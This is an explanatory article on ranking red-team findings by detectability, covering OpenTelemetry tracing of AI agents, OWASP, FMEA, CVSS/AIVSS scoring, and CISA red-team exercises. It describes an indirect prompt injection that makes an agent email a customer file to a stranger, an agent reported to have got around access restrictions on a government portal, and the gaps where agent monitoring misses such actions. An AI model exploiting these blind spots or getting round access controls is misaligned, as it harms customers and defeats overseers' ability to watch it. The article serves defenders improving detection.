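# Ranking red-team findings by whether monitoring would have caught them

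## What a red-team finding is and what monitoring can record

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems to learn what a real adversary could do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computer systems in the 1980s. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it spread quickly to language models, where it means structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, mostly in a controlled setting and with the developer's help.

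A finding is one attack or failure that a red team showed to work, together with the evidence for it. Language models can behave differently on each attempt, so for AI systems the evidence includes how often the attack or failure occurs. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, tells testers to report an attack's success rate along with the steps to reproduce it.

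Red teams tend to report more findings than the system's owner can fix at once, so someone has to rank them. Security teams commonly use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to help decide what to fix first. It gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score combines impact (what the attacker gains or breaks) with exploitability (how easy the attack is, for instance whether it works over a network or needs physical access to the machine). According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". Rapid7 (2023), a security company, adds that in the current version, the metrics that would bring the score closer to risk depend on facts that only the organisation running the software knows.

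Findings against AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and then acts by calling tools such as a database or an email program, call for somewhat different questions. OWASP suggests ranking these findings by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it.

None of these criteria covers whether the defender would notice the attack. Suppose a red team has two findings against the same agent that rank equally on severity and ease of attack. One attack raises an alert within two minutes, and an employee cuts off the agent's access. The other leaves no trace that anyone reads, and a real attacker could go on using it for months. Base scores leave detection out because they describe the flaw itself and apply to everyone who runs the software, whereas detection depends on one defender's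 equipment and staff and may change whenever someone edits a rule. Some older scales do score detection. A red team's official purpose is also wider than listing flaws. Under the definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a red team shows both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

### What an agent's activity leaves on record

Whether monitoring would catch a red-team finding depends first on what the system records. An agent's observability stack is the set of logs, traces, detection rules, monitors and review queues that show what the running system does. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for logs and traces, has conventions for generative AI. The coding agents VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code all export records through OpenTelemetry.

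The record is made up of spans, each a timed entry for one operation. In an example from OpenTelemetry's May 2026 blog post *Inside the LLM Call*, a question to a coding agent produces a small tree of spans, with a top-level span for the agent and, beneath it, one span for each model call and one for each tool use.

In a hypothetical case, a lender runs an agent that looks up customer files and answers enquiries by email. A red team hides an instruction in material that the agent reads (an attack called indirect prompt injection), and the agent emails a customer's file to someone else's address. The trace has a span for the agent, several for the model, one for the file lookup and one for the email tool. By default, the email span records the tool's name, how long the call took and, if the call failed, the type of error, but not the recipient's address or the attachment. Apart from timings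 and token counts (how much text the model read and wrote), the trace looks the same as that of a correctly addressed email.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion for agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, label each field as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. The fields that carry content are opt-in.

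| Part of the record | Default record | Added only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Model name, token counts, reason the model stopped | System instructions, chat history, text of the replies |
| Tool calls | Tool name, type and description, identifier of the call | Arguments, such as an email address |
| Tool results | Type of error, if the call failed | The result itself |
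| Document retrieval | Identifier of the data source | Search query and the documents found |
| Reasoning text | Number of reasoning tokens | The text, where the provider supplies it |
| Identity | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Nothing further |
| Network | Address and port of the server that runs the model | Nothing further |

OpenTelemetry leaves content out of traces by default because the content is sensitive and often large. A trace that shows a customer file leaving the company may contain a second copy of the file, with its own storage cost and legal duties. Operators can instead record content directly in the spans, which suits testing environments. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with only a reference in the span. Products such as Apache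 Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, have adopted the default. Its manual page *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* explains that switching on tracing records token counts, the model's name, latency, tool names and the reason the model stopped, but recording prompts and replies requires a further setting.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might explain why the lender's agent chose that address. OpenTelemetry's Python code treats reasoning text as one kind of message part, so it is recorded only with the rest of the message content. Without content capture, an investigator has at most the number of reasoning tokens, a field in *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of attributes. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions don't expose a model's private reasoning either.

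Identity and network events also need other sources. The generative-AI fields identify the agent but not the employee who owns it or the credential it used. Goli (2026) observes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that it is hard to establish who did what when agents work through shared accounts or borrowed user credentials. The network address in the record belongs to the server that runs the model, so the lender would have to check its mail server or firewall to learn where the email went.

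OpenTelemetry's conventions may change. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. According to Wang, as of 21 August it still labelled them as in development and had made no official release.

### Where monitoring can lose an attack

Between the agent's email and a person who does something about it lie six points at which the attack can drop out of sight.

The lender's monitoring may never receive the activity. Coverage is the share of activity that reaches monitoring, and it falls short when, for example, a sales team runs its own copy of the agent outside the monitored environment. It also falls short when a tool runs in the lender's own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add tracing by hand for tools that automatic instrumentation misses, so a tool that a developer forgot may leave no span. Sampling, which keeps only some traces to save money, also lowers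 coverage. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at the start of a span to guide sampling, and for a tool call the only field listed is the kind of operation. A sampler that decides at the start of the span therefore keeps or drops the record of the misdirected email without regard to where the email went.

In other cases, the record lacks the detail that would show the harm. The default settings leave that detail out of the record of the lender's email, and a setting that cuts long messages short can do the same. An agent under attack may also suppress or alter its own logs, and OWASP advises penetration testers to verify that it cannot. Goli warns that adopting a logging standard does not prove that the system captured the relevant record.

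If the lender has turned content capture on, the log contains the address, but something still has to read it. OpenTelemetry's conventions include fields for an evaluator's score and explanation, but the operator has to supply the evaluator. It may be a fixed rule, such as one that flags any attachment sent to an address missing from the customer's file. It may also be a monitor, which is a program, often a language model, that reads the agent's record and flags suspicious activity. The rule would catch this email, but a monitor might well pass it because the record shows an ordinary enquiry, an ordinary lookup and a polite reply.

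A flag is only a mark on a record, and no person has seen it yet. When there are more flags than people can read, operators set a threshold and send only the flags that score above it to reviewers as alerts. If the lender's threshold is 8 out of 10 and the email scores 6, the flag stays in a database.

A reviewer may wrongly dismiss an alert. For example, the reviewer might see a support agent emailing a customer file, which the agent does hundreds of times a day, and close the case. OWASP recommends that red teams attack this step to learn whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue from repeated approval requests can defeat human checks that work under normal conditions.

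The last item is detection delay, the time from the harmful action to escalation, which is a reviewer's decision that an alert needs a response. The acceptable delay depends on the harm. If the agent sent a link to the file, the lender can disable the link within the hour and perhaps lose nothing. If it attached the file, the contents are out of the lender's control in seconds, and a quick escalation mainly helps the customer take precautions. In a real case that Goli cites, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency Services Australia received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later. That is the time until the victim knew, which may be longer than the time until someone at OpenAI knew.

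These losses need different fixes, from adding a line of tracing code to adding reviewers. They also compound, so even an excellent monitor misses every attack in half of an agent's activity if it receives only the other half.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a successful attack for which no alert led to a response in time to limit the harm. The lender's email is a silent failure if nobody opened the log that fully recorded it, or if a reviewer read the alert and closed it. It is still a silent failure if the customer calls the next day to complain, because the customer detected it. An attack is not a silent failure if a filter blocked it, or if it succeeded but an alert led to a prompt response. The same attack can therefore be a silent failure at one company but not at another.

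Engineers often use the phrase differently, to describe an agent that reports success on a task it did not complete. For example, a support agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the refund tool had returned an error. This can happen without an attacker, and the remedy is to check the agent's work against the result. An agent under attack may also give a false report, so the two problems can occur together, but the narrow definition concerns only whether the defender responded.

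To learn whether a finding is a silent failure, a tester has to include the monitoring in the test. OWASP recommends attacking the whole system, with its filters and detection in place as in production, instead of the model alone. A tester can also replay or re-run a successful attack later. A replay passes the stored record of the attack through monitoring again, unchanged, so any difference in the outcome comes from the monitoring. A re-run recreates the situation and lets the agent or attacker act afresh, so the attack itself may unfold differently.

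No published standard for AI agents appears to rank red-team findings by whether monitoring would have caught them. Anyone who wants to do this has to combine security practice, in which testers compare what the attackers did with what the defenders saw, with the work of AI companies that test their own monitors using attacks designed for that purpose. For general guidance on red teaming, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page lists a manual with an eight-phase method, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that an earlier OWASP guide counts an organisation's detection and response among the essential things to test.

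The nearest match is one step in OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection. If an attack succeeds but raises an alert, the tester should consider how much the response and its speed would reduce the harm, and may accept the risk and count the test as passed on that basis. For example, the lender's email could pass if the agent had sent a link and a reviewer disabled it within minutes. But the step includes no numerical measure of detection and no way to compare an attack that reviewers catch half the time with one they almost never catch.

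## How OWASP and failure mode analysis score detection

Two established methods of ranking risks score detection but weight it very differently. OWASP wrote its Risk Rating Methodology for software. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from engineering, where teams use it to decide which possible defects to deal with first.

### OWASP averages eight scores

In OWASP's method, risk is likelihood times impact. The tester estimates likelihood from eight factors, scoring each from 0 to 9 by choosing from a short list of options. Four factors cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access or resources they need, and how many of them there are. Three cover how easy the weakness is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, and how well attackers know about it. The eighth, intrusion detection, is how likely the defender is to detect an exploit.

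| Intrusion detection | Score |
|---|---|
| The application itself detects attacks as they happen | 1 |
| Someone reads the logs | 3 |
| Logs exist, but nobody reads them | 8 |
| No logs | 9 |

The largest step, from 3 to 8, separates logs that someone reviews from logs that nobody reads. An unread log scores only one point better than no log, which makes sense because nobody notices the attack either way. But the options describe what the defender has set up, not how well it works. For example, the lender whose agent emailed a customer's file to the wrong address qualifies for a 3 if an employee reviews the traces every Friday, even though the traces omit the address and Friday is too late to recover the attachment.

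The tester averages the eight scores. An average below 3 is a low likelihood, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. Impact uses the same bands, and a grid combines likelihood and impact into an overall severity, with critical as the highest level. Raising the intrusion detection score from 1 to 9 adds eight points to the sum and one point to the average.

A one-point change in likelihood often leaves a finding's severity unchanged. In OWASP's worked example, the eight likelihood scores add up to 35, for an average of 4.375. The example gives intrusion detection a 2, which isn't one of the four options. A score of 1 would make the likelihood 4.25, and a 9 would make it 5.25. Both are medium, so the finding gets the same severity whether the defender actively watches for the attack or keeps no log. Detection affects severity only if the other seven scores put the average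 close to a boundary between likelihood levels.

Organisations can change this, because OWASP invites them to add factors, adjust scores and give more weight to the factors that matter most to them. If detection counts *w* times as much as each of the other seven factors, raising its score from 1 to 9 raises the likelihood by 8*w* ÷ (7 + *w*). A weight of 7 would make detection half of the total and raise the likelihood by four points. OWASP doesn't suggest a weight, but it does suggest that users tune the model until its ratings match those of experts. After years of debate about how to weight attackers' skill, the page now opens with a disclaimer that points to more mature methods.

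### FMEA multiplies three

Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. According to AIAG (2019), an association of carmakers and their suppliers, FMEA is the car industry's most common method of risk analysis. A team lists the ways a part or process could fail, then rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection. A detection score of 10 means the failure is almost undetectable.

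In the traditional version, the team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. An example in *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) has a severity of 5, a probability of 3 and a detection rating of 6, for an RPN of 90. The same failure would score 15 with a detection rating of 1 and 150 with a rating of 10. Going from the best detection rating to the worst can therefore multiply an RPN by ten, while it adds at most one point to OWASP's likelihood.

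The two methods can put the same findings in opposite orders. Suppose a red team gets customer files out of the lender's system in two ways. One attack starts at the public enquiry form. It is easy to find and carry out, but a rule in the application flags it at once and staff respond. The other attack is hard to find and carry out, but it uses a tool that a developer forgot to trace, so it leaves no record. Both could expose thousands of files, so both have a high impact, and the likely attackers are the same. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

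| | Enquiry form | Untraced tool |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacker factors, added up | 31 | 31 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness | 6 | 1 |
| Intrusion detection | 1 | 9 |
| **OWASP likelihood** | 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 (high) | 47 ÷ 8 = 5.875 (medium) |
| **OWASP severity, given high impact** | Critical | High |
| **RPN (severity × occurrence × detection)** | 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 | 8 × 3 × 10 = 240 |

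OWASP's method ranks the enquiry form as the lender's first priority, while RPN ranks the untraced tool first, with more than double the form's score. If the lender adds tracing and an effective detection rule to the tool, its RPN drops from 240 to 48. Its OWASP likelihood drops to 4.875, which is still medium, so its severity stays high.

Neither result is clearly right. The priority of an unnoticed attack should depend on how much more harm the attacker can do while undetected, and neither method includes an estimate of that extra harm.

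FMEA's detection rating was also designed for a different problem. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* describes it as the likelihood of detection in later tests. An inspector who finds a cracked part before it leaves the factory prevents the accident, whereas a reviewer who reads an alert about a successful attack can only limit the damage. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether a hazard becomes less severe just because someone can detect it. Detecting the cracked part lowers the chance of harm but not its severity. Detecting an attack in progress can also reduce the severity, but only if the delay is short enough.

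### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Both methods use ordinal ratings, which put things in order without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. A lecture on scales from the University of Oslo (2021) makes a similar point with temperatures. Going from 2 to 4.75 degrees Celsius is arithmetically a 137.5% rise, but the percentage is meaningless because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Ordinal ratings support even less arithmetic, because the differences between them have no fixed size.

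A severe but rare failure (9 × 2 × 5) and a minor but fairly common one (3 × 6 × 5) both score 90. Suppose a severity of 9 means a loss a thousand times as large as a severity of 3, and an occurrence of 6 means a failure is twenty times as frequent as an occurrence of 2. The rare failure then causes fifty times as much loss on average, yet both get the same priority. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, gives an example in which risks with the same score can differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

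Detection ratings can hide large differences in the same way. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, compares a failure rated 10 × 8 × 3 with one rated 3 × 8 × 10. Both score 240. Inspectors will catch nearly all cases of the first failure, but any they miss can kill a customer. They will miss most cases of the second, which causes a minor annoyance at worst. Under the older car-industry rules, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN.

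Averaging has a milder form of the same fault. OWASP set the five-point gap between reviewed and unreviewed logs by judgement, and averaging treats it as equal to a five-point gap in, say, attackers' motive. The Oslo lecture gives OWASP's method as an example of a calculation that needs checking against evidence.

Defenders of RPN usually say that it is a tool for setting priorities, not a measurement of risk. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* takes this view and recommends working on a failure that scores 900 before one that scores 30. That advice is hard to fault, because a score of 900 requires ratings of at least 9 on all three scales, but most real choices involve much closer scores. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a field of radiotherapy that still uses RPN, concedes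 that the number "is not reliably suited for prioritization".

The car industry has moved away from multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings into a risk priority number (RPN). AIAG (2008) suggested that RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced it with "action priority" tables. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that a single table covers all 1,000 combinations of the three ratings and assigns each a high, medium or low priority. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced the method.

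A table still depends on its makers' judgement, but they can consider each combination directly instead of accepting the result of a multiplication. In the lender's case, the two attacks have the same severity and the enquiry form has the higher occurrence, so such a table would probably rank the enquiry form first, as OWASP's method does.

The reasons for ranking detection last in failure mode analysis don't necessarily apply to red-team findings. Unlike a failing car part, an attacker who learns that one tool is unmonitored can choose that tool and keep using it. The 2019 handbook has a separate supplement on monitoring and system response, with its own ratings for frequency and monitoring, which is closer to watching an agent at work than factory inspection is. Weighting detection correctly for attacks probably requires estimates of probability and loss instead of ratings.

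### Three meanings of "detectability"

Even a well-designed scale produces unreliable scores if its users disagree about what "detectability" means. In security documents, it can mean how easily an attacker finds a weakness, how easily a tester finds it, or how likely the defender is to notice when someone exploits it.

Some of these meanings raise a risk score and others lower it. A weakness is more dangerous if attackers can find it easily, but less dangerous if testers can, provided the owner fixes it before an attacker arrives. An attack that the defender is likely to notice is also less dangerous, but the defender then responds to the attacker, and the weakness may remain. Attackers and testers can use the same scanning tool, so a single score for "easy to find" may reflect both the threat of an attack and the chance to fix the weakness first.

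OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology scores attackers' ease of discovery separately from intrusion detection. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) explains the ranking in the 2017 OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks to web applications. That ranking uses a different label, "detectability", for one of its three likelihood factors. Each factor is scored from 1 to 3, and a higher detectability score means a higher risk. Security misconfiguration, for example, gets 3 for exploitability, 3 for prevalence and 3 for detectability. The average of 3, multiplied by a technical impact of 2, gives 6. With a detectability of 1, the result would be about 4.7.

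In FMEA, by contrast, a failure that is easy to detect gets a low detection rating, which lowers its RPN. Someone who read OWASP's 2017 factor as the chance that monitoring catches an attack would therefore rank findings backwards, with the most visible attacks at the top.

Contributors to OWASP's API Security project, which covers the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, have confused detecting an exploit with discovering a vulnerability. In *Risk factors in all categories need rewrite*, posted on the project's issue tracker, planetlevel objected that most of the detectability entries in a draft discussed how a defender would detect exploits, for instance through logging. The draft used the Top 10's scoring method, which calls for rating how hard the vulnerability is to discover. If the drafters gave an attack a high score because logs would reveal it, they would have raised its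 risk for a reason that should lower it.

The useful quantity for a red-team finding is the detection probability, the chance that an attack of that kind is escalated in time. We can infer almost nothing about this probability from a tester's success in finding the weakness, because testers may have source code, inside knowledge or permission to make noise that a real attacker would avoid.

### When a penetration test raises no alert

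The OWASP Top 10 treats a lack of detection as a weakness in itself. The current edition, from 2025, ranks logging and alerting failures ninth, and myctrl.tools' *Security Logging and Alerting Failures* reproduces the text of that category. One of the listed failures is that penetration tests and automated security scans "do not trigger alerts". By that standard, a red team that gets in unnoticed has found both the weakness it used and a failure in monitoring.

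The clause also appears in OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), the same category in the previous edition, which notes that testing for this weakness often involves interviews or asking whether anyone detected the attacks during a penetration test. For 2025, OWASP changed "monitoring" to "alerting" in the category's name to stress that a log entry has to lead to action. The 2025 text also counts it as a failure if nobody reviews alerts within a reasonable time, if false positives bury the important alerts, or if staff have no usable instructions for responding. OWASP's list therefore includes several of the points at which the lender could miss its agent's email.

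In one of OWASP's example cases, a children's health plan learned from an outside party that an attacker had accessed and modified thousands of sensitive records. The system had no logging or monitoring, and the breach, which affected more than 3.5 million children, may have gone on for over seven years.

OWASP calls this category very difficult to test for and counts only 723 matching entries in the public vulnerability data. The category kept its place on the list because security practitioners voted for it in a survey for the third time.

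The clause is an easy test of monitoring, though, because a scan that sends thousands of requests may well set off an alert at a company that would miss a single misdirected email. Like OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection, the clause also gives no way to rank one missed attack against another.

### Detection in CVSS 4.0 and OWASP's score for AI agents

CVSS base scores leave out detection, and the rest of the current version has no metric for it either. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, has four groups of metrics. Besides the base group, a threat group covers whether attackers are already using the flaw, and an environmental group adjusts the score to one organisation's systems. The fourth group, the supplemental metrics, does not affect the score. As SecurityWeek lists them, these metrics cover matters such as safety,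 recovery and the effort of responding, but not detection.

The CVSS specification mentions logging only as an example of damage to integrity, where insufficient logs let a user deny having done something. CVSS also leaves out how easy a vulnerability is to discover, because assessors must assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly.

An organisation could still account for detection through the environmental metrics, which consider security controls that reduce an attack's consequences. If the lender's staff reliably disable a leaked link within minutes, an analyst might lower the confidentiality impact from high to low. But the specification has no rule for how fast or reliable the response must be, and the final score doesn't show that it depends on staff watching a queue.

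OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, builds on CVSS. In version 0.8, OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for features that make an agent more dangerous:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory across sessions. The threat multiplier reflects whether working exploits exist and is 0.97 by default. One of the ten features, opacity, concerns logs and scores 0 if an investigator can fully trace the agent's actions, 0.5 if the logs are partial, and 1 if nobody can establish why the agent acted. None of the ten covers whether anyone would notice an attack in time, so an agent with perfect logs that nobody reads still scores 0 for opacity.

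Opacity also has little influence on the score. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, multiplied by 0.97. That is about 0.46 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3, and about 0.06 for one with a score of 9.4. OWASP's example of an untraceable agent, in which a coding error leaves logs missing or wrong, scores 5.3 under CVSS and 8.3 under AIVSS. With an opacity of 0 it would still score 7.8, which is in the same "high" band, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. OWASP sets opacity to 1 in all ten of its worked examples, so it doesn't help distinguish those risks from one another.

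Monitoring could lower a finding's score through the mitigation factor, which is 1 by default and falls to 0.67 for strong mitigations. The organisation must have validated these mitigations and be able to enforce them consistently. A factor of 0.67 would lower the untraceable agent's score to 5.5, in the medium band. OWASP's definitions don't distinguish between a control that blocks an attack and one that alerts a person to it, so the assessor has to decide whether monitoring qualifies.

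The lowest-scoring of the ten examples, at 7.1, is an attack that gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the system that monitors its behaviour. The attack's CVSS score is only 2.1 because the direct harm is small. Wrong answers would accumulate if the attack went unnoticed for months, but neither score accounts for how long it lasts.

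## CISA red-team exercises that tried to provoke a response

A red team can go unnoticed because the defenders' monitoring is poor or because the team hid well, though OWASP counts a penetration test that raises no alert as a failure of monitoring. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs its red-team tests in two phases, which helps to separate these explanations. The tests usually last about three months and target the networks of organisations that ask for them. In the first phase, the team breaks in, tries to stay unseen and heads for the systems that matter most to the organisation. In the second, it does things that ought to attract attention and records whether they trigger a response from staff, procedures or software.

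CISA calls these deliberate provocations "measurable events". They take place on ordinary office networks, but detection and response fail there at much the same points as with AI agents. For each event, CISA (2023) lists where the defenders should have noticed it and what they should have done next. An alert alone isn't enough if, for example, a new administrator account appears on a server. The defenders should see it in the Windows event logs, find out where the change came from, check it with the server's owner and plan a response.

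The lender in the earlier examples could test its agent the same way. Its red team would have the agent email an invented customer's file to an outside address, after writing down which rule should flag the email, who should get the alert and how soon that person should act.

### The 2022 assessment

The first of these advisories describes a 2022 test of a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. CISA judged its security programme mature. The organisation ran regular penetration tests and fixed the problems found. The red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack any of the passwords for 610 service accounts. It got in by phishing, moved between sites and took control of workstations connected to two sensitive systems. A multifactor authentication prompt kept it out of one system, and it ran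 out of time before trying its plan for the other.

During the first phase, the red team received no sign that anyone had noticed its activity. In these exercises, a few insiders, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the test and can confirm that something suspicious found by defenders belongs to the red team. The trusted agents gave no such confirmation during this phase.

CISA's advisory lists 13 measurable events from the red team's assessment, and the organisation reacted to three of them. It isolated a machine that was collecting information about the network's users and computers, and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. The other ten events drew no reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system and the creation of an account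 with control over the whole Windows network. CISA's summary that the organisation "did not detect the red team's activity throughout the assessment", even when the team tried to provoke a response, is therefore slightly too strong.

Ten misses out of 13 are unlikely to be bad luck. If the organisation had an even chance of reacting to each event, and the events were independent, it would miss ten or more only about 5% of the time. The events were not independent, though, and CISA expected four of the ten to be detected only in the Windows event logs. If nobody was watching those logs for this kind of activity, that one fault explains all four misses, and fixing it might prevent them.

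### The assessment published in November 2024

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers a different critical infrastructure organisation. In the first phase, endpoint software, which watches individual computers, stopped the red team's phishing attempt and raised an alert that the defenders neither read nor answered. The red team then got in through a backdoor that had probably been on a web server since an earlier security test.

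CISA considered the backdoor so dangerous that it officially told the organisation about it. The defenders started hunting for intruders, and over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines. They noticed that an administrator's key was being used at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time, which led them to discover that the team controlled an important management server. The defenders did this competently, but they were acting on a tip from the attackers, so their success is weak evidence about whether routine monitoring would have caught the team. They missed the team's main activity in the Windows part of the network. They also failed to notice the team for months on older machines, where monitoring coverage was inadequate because there was no endpoint software.

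Before CISA arrived, the organisation's security staff had warned management about outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk. CISA concluded that management had misjudged both the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

In the second phase, the team again carried out 13 measurable events. The table shows some of these, plus the phishing alert from the first phase. CISA describes the reactions but does not sort them by stage, so the last column is an interpretation.

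| Type of event | What the organisation reported | Where detection failed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (first phase) | Endpoint software stopped it and raised an alert | Nobody read the alert |
| New administrator accounts on a workstation and a server | An automated process took away their administrator rights but left the accounts in place | Nothing flagged the event |
| Unencrypted connection from a workstation to an outside server | The organisation blocked the traffic | Nobody appears to have identified the workstation |
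| New account with control over the whole Windows network | Nothing the first time | The alert for this event was switched off |
| Transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt, and the second succeeded; the organisation cut off the machine hours later | The response came after the data had left |
| Use of a top-level administrator account to run programs on other machines | Nothing | Unclear; CISA recommends watching Windows logs for it |

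When the red team and the trusted agents discovered that the alert was switched off, the organisation turned it on and the team created an account again. This time the trusted agents sent back a screenshot of the alert on a monitoring dashboard. The re-run shows that the rule works and that the repair took only a change of setting. It does not show that an analyst would have opened the alert on an ordinary day, and there is real doubt about that because CISA found that the organisation's staff had left other alerts from the exercise unreviewed.

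As in 2022, it was mainly employees who detected the simulated ransomware. Two of the nine affected users reported it, and the security staff then identified every machine involved. Five users probably just restarted their computers, and another kept closing the program and carried on working. Ransomware is visible on the victim's screen, so even fewer users would probably have reported a quiet theft of files.

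### Blocking an attack without knowing about it

In four of the 13 events, automated controls acted and no person is known to have followed up. The controls removed administrator rights from two new accounts, deleted a known malicious file, and locked several administrators' accounts after the red team triggered the password policy. The locked accounts reopened within minutes. Someone who counts only blocked actions might score at least three of these events as successes for the defence, but CISA records no detection for the two new accounts and no active response to the lockouts.

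Blocking stops one action, while detection alerts the defender that someone is attempting such actions and may already be inside. If an attacker creates an administrator account on a server and the account then loses its rights, the attacker still has whatever access made creating it possible. The malicious file is a stronger example because it was on a domain controller, the type of server that manages logins across a Windows network. Anyone who can put a file there already has extensive control, and CISA advises urgently investigating any block on such a machine.

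An unreported block may help the attacker more than the defender. When its first data transfer failed, the red team knew to try something else, and its second attempt worked. Blocking the workstation's outside connection left the attackers in control of the workstation and free to connect somewhere else. The phishing attempt did no direct harm, so it was not a silent failure. But if someone had read the alert, the organisation would have known it was being targeted before the team found the backdoor.

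Monitoring without blocking also failed. The organisation had installed a web application firewall to protect the outdated web server but set it only to monitor traffic. This left the server open to attack, and the defenders still did not know about the backdoor.

A ranking of red-team findings should therefore record prevention and detection separately. Suppose the lender's mail server refuses an email its agent tries to send to a stranger. The customer's file is safe for now, but the hidden instruction is still in the material the agent reads, and the agent may follow it later with a different tool. If the refusal produces no alert, the finding should get a better impact score but the same detection score as before.

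### Two organisations and similar attacks in 2026

CISA's assessment of August 2026 comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the agency tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the security operations centre, which watches for attacks, isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government organisation, the red team moved from its first workstations to take over the Windows network and reach sensitive business systems and cloud resources, and nobody responded.

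The government organisation's software detected some of the red team's activity, so the title of The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) is slightly too strong. The red team had gained access to the security staff's email and could see alerts of low and medium severity arrive, but the staff did not act on them. Thousands of false alarms from normal business activity, many rated more severe, had buried the real alerts.

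Defenders investigated one real alert but dismissed it as a false positive because they could not work out who owned the server. The organisation also had several security operations centres without access to one another's data, and, according to The Hacker News, analysts had no escalation procedures and little authority to act. More logging would probably have made no difference here, because the failure came after the software had flagged the attack. Severity ratings that rank routine business activity above an intruder's activity can be as harmful as missing logs.

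After the water organisation's defenders cut off the red team, trusted agents gave the team access to another machine so that the test could continue as if nobody had noticed the phishing. From there the team took over the Windows network and reached sensitive systems and cloud resources. According to Starks, the defenders detected the team again at a gateway to the industrial equipment and isolated that machine. The same staff caught the phishing within minutes but let later stages of the attack go much further. Each finding needs its own detection score, because a single score for the whole organisation would hide this difference.

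CISA attributes the gap between the two organisations mainly to people and processes. The comparison supports that view but doesn't prove it, because the attacks differed. At the government organisation, for instance, the phishing emails came from an internal address, which may have made them look more ordinary to staff.

### How much the exercises can prove

In the assessment published in 2024, the red team could not see all of the defenders' responses. The assessment also had no white team, a neutral group that knows about the exercise and helps to judge the response. An analyst may therefore have noticed something and never reported it, even where the entry is "none identified". Comparing the attack with the defenders' logs step by step, as testers do under the European TIBER-EU framework, would settle many such cases.

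The organisations were also volunteers. They may care more about security than most, in which case typical monitoring is worse than these results suggest. Or they may have asked for a test because they already suspected a problem. CISA has a separate programme of unannounced tests on federal agencies. It measures how long an intruder could remain on the network, which is closer to detection delay. Public reports of any of this work are rare. The first two advisories describe one organisation each and the third describes two, which is far too few to estimate how often organisations miss a given kind of attack.

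Even for a single organisation, most events happened only once. Defenders who catch an attack 60% of the time still miss it 40% of the time, so one miss cannot distinguish them from defenders who never catch it. The lender can easily do better by having its agent send the same test email fifty times, on different days and to different reviewers.

Timing may also have made the organisation in the 2024 advisory look better than it was. Its defenders had spent weeks hunting a known intruder during the first phase, so they were probably more alert than usual when the measurable events began.

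Defenders who miss a measurable event, which the red team carries out openly, would very likely miss a careful version of it too, but a careful attacker may still get past defenders who catch the event. For example, endpoint protection removed a well-known malicious file from the domain controller, but the organisation's endpoint products had detected only a few of the programs that the same red team used when it was trying to hide.

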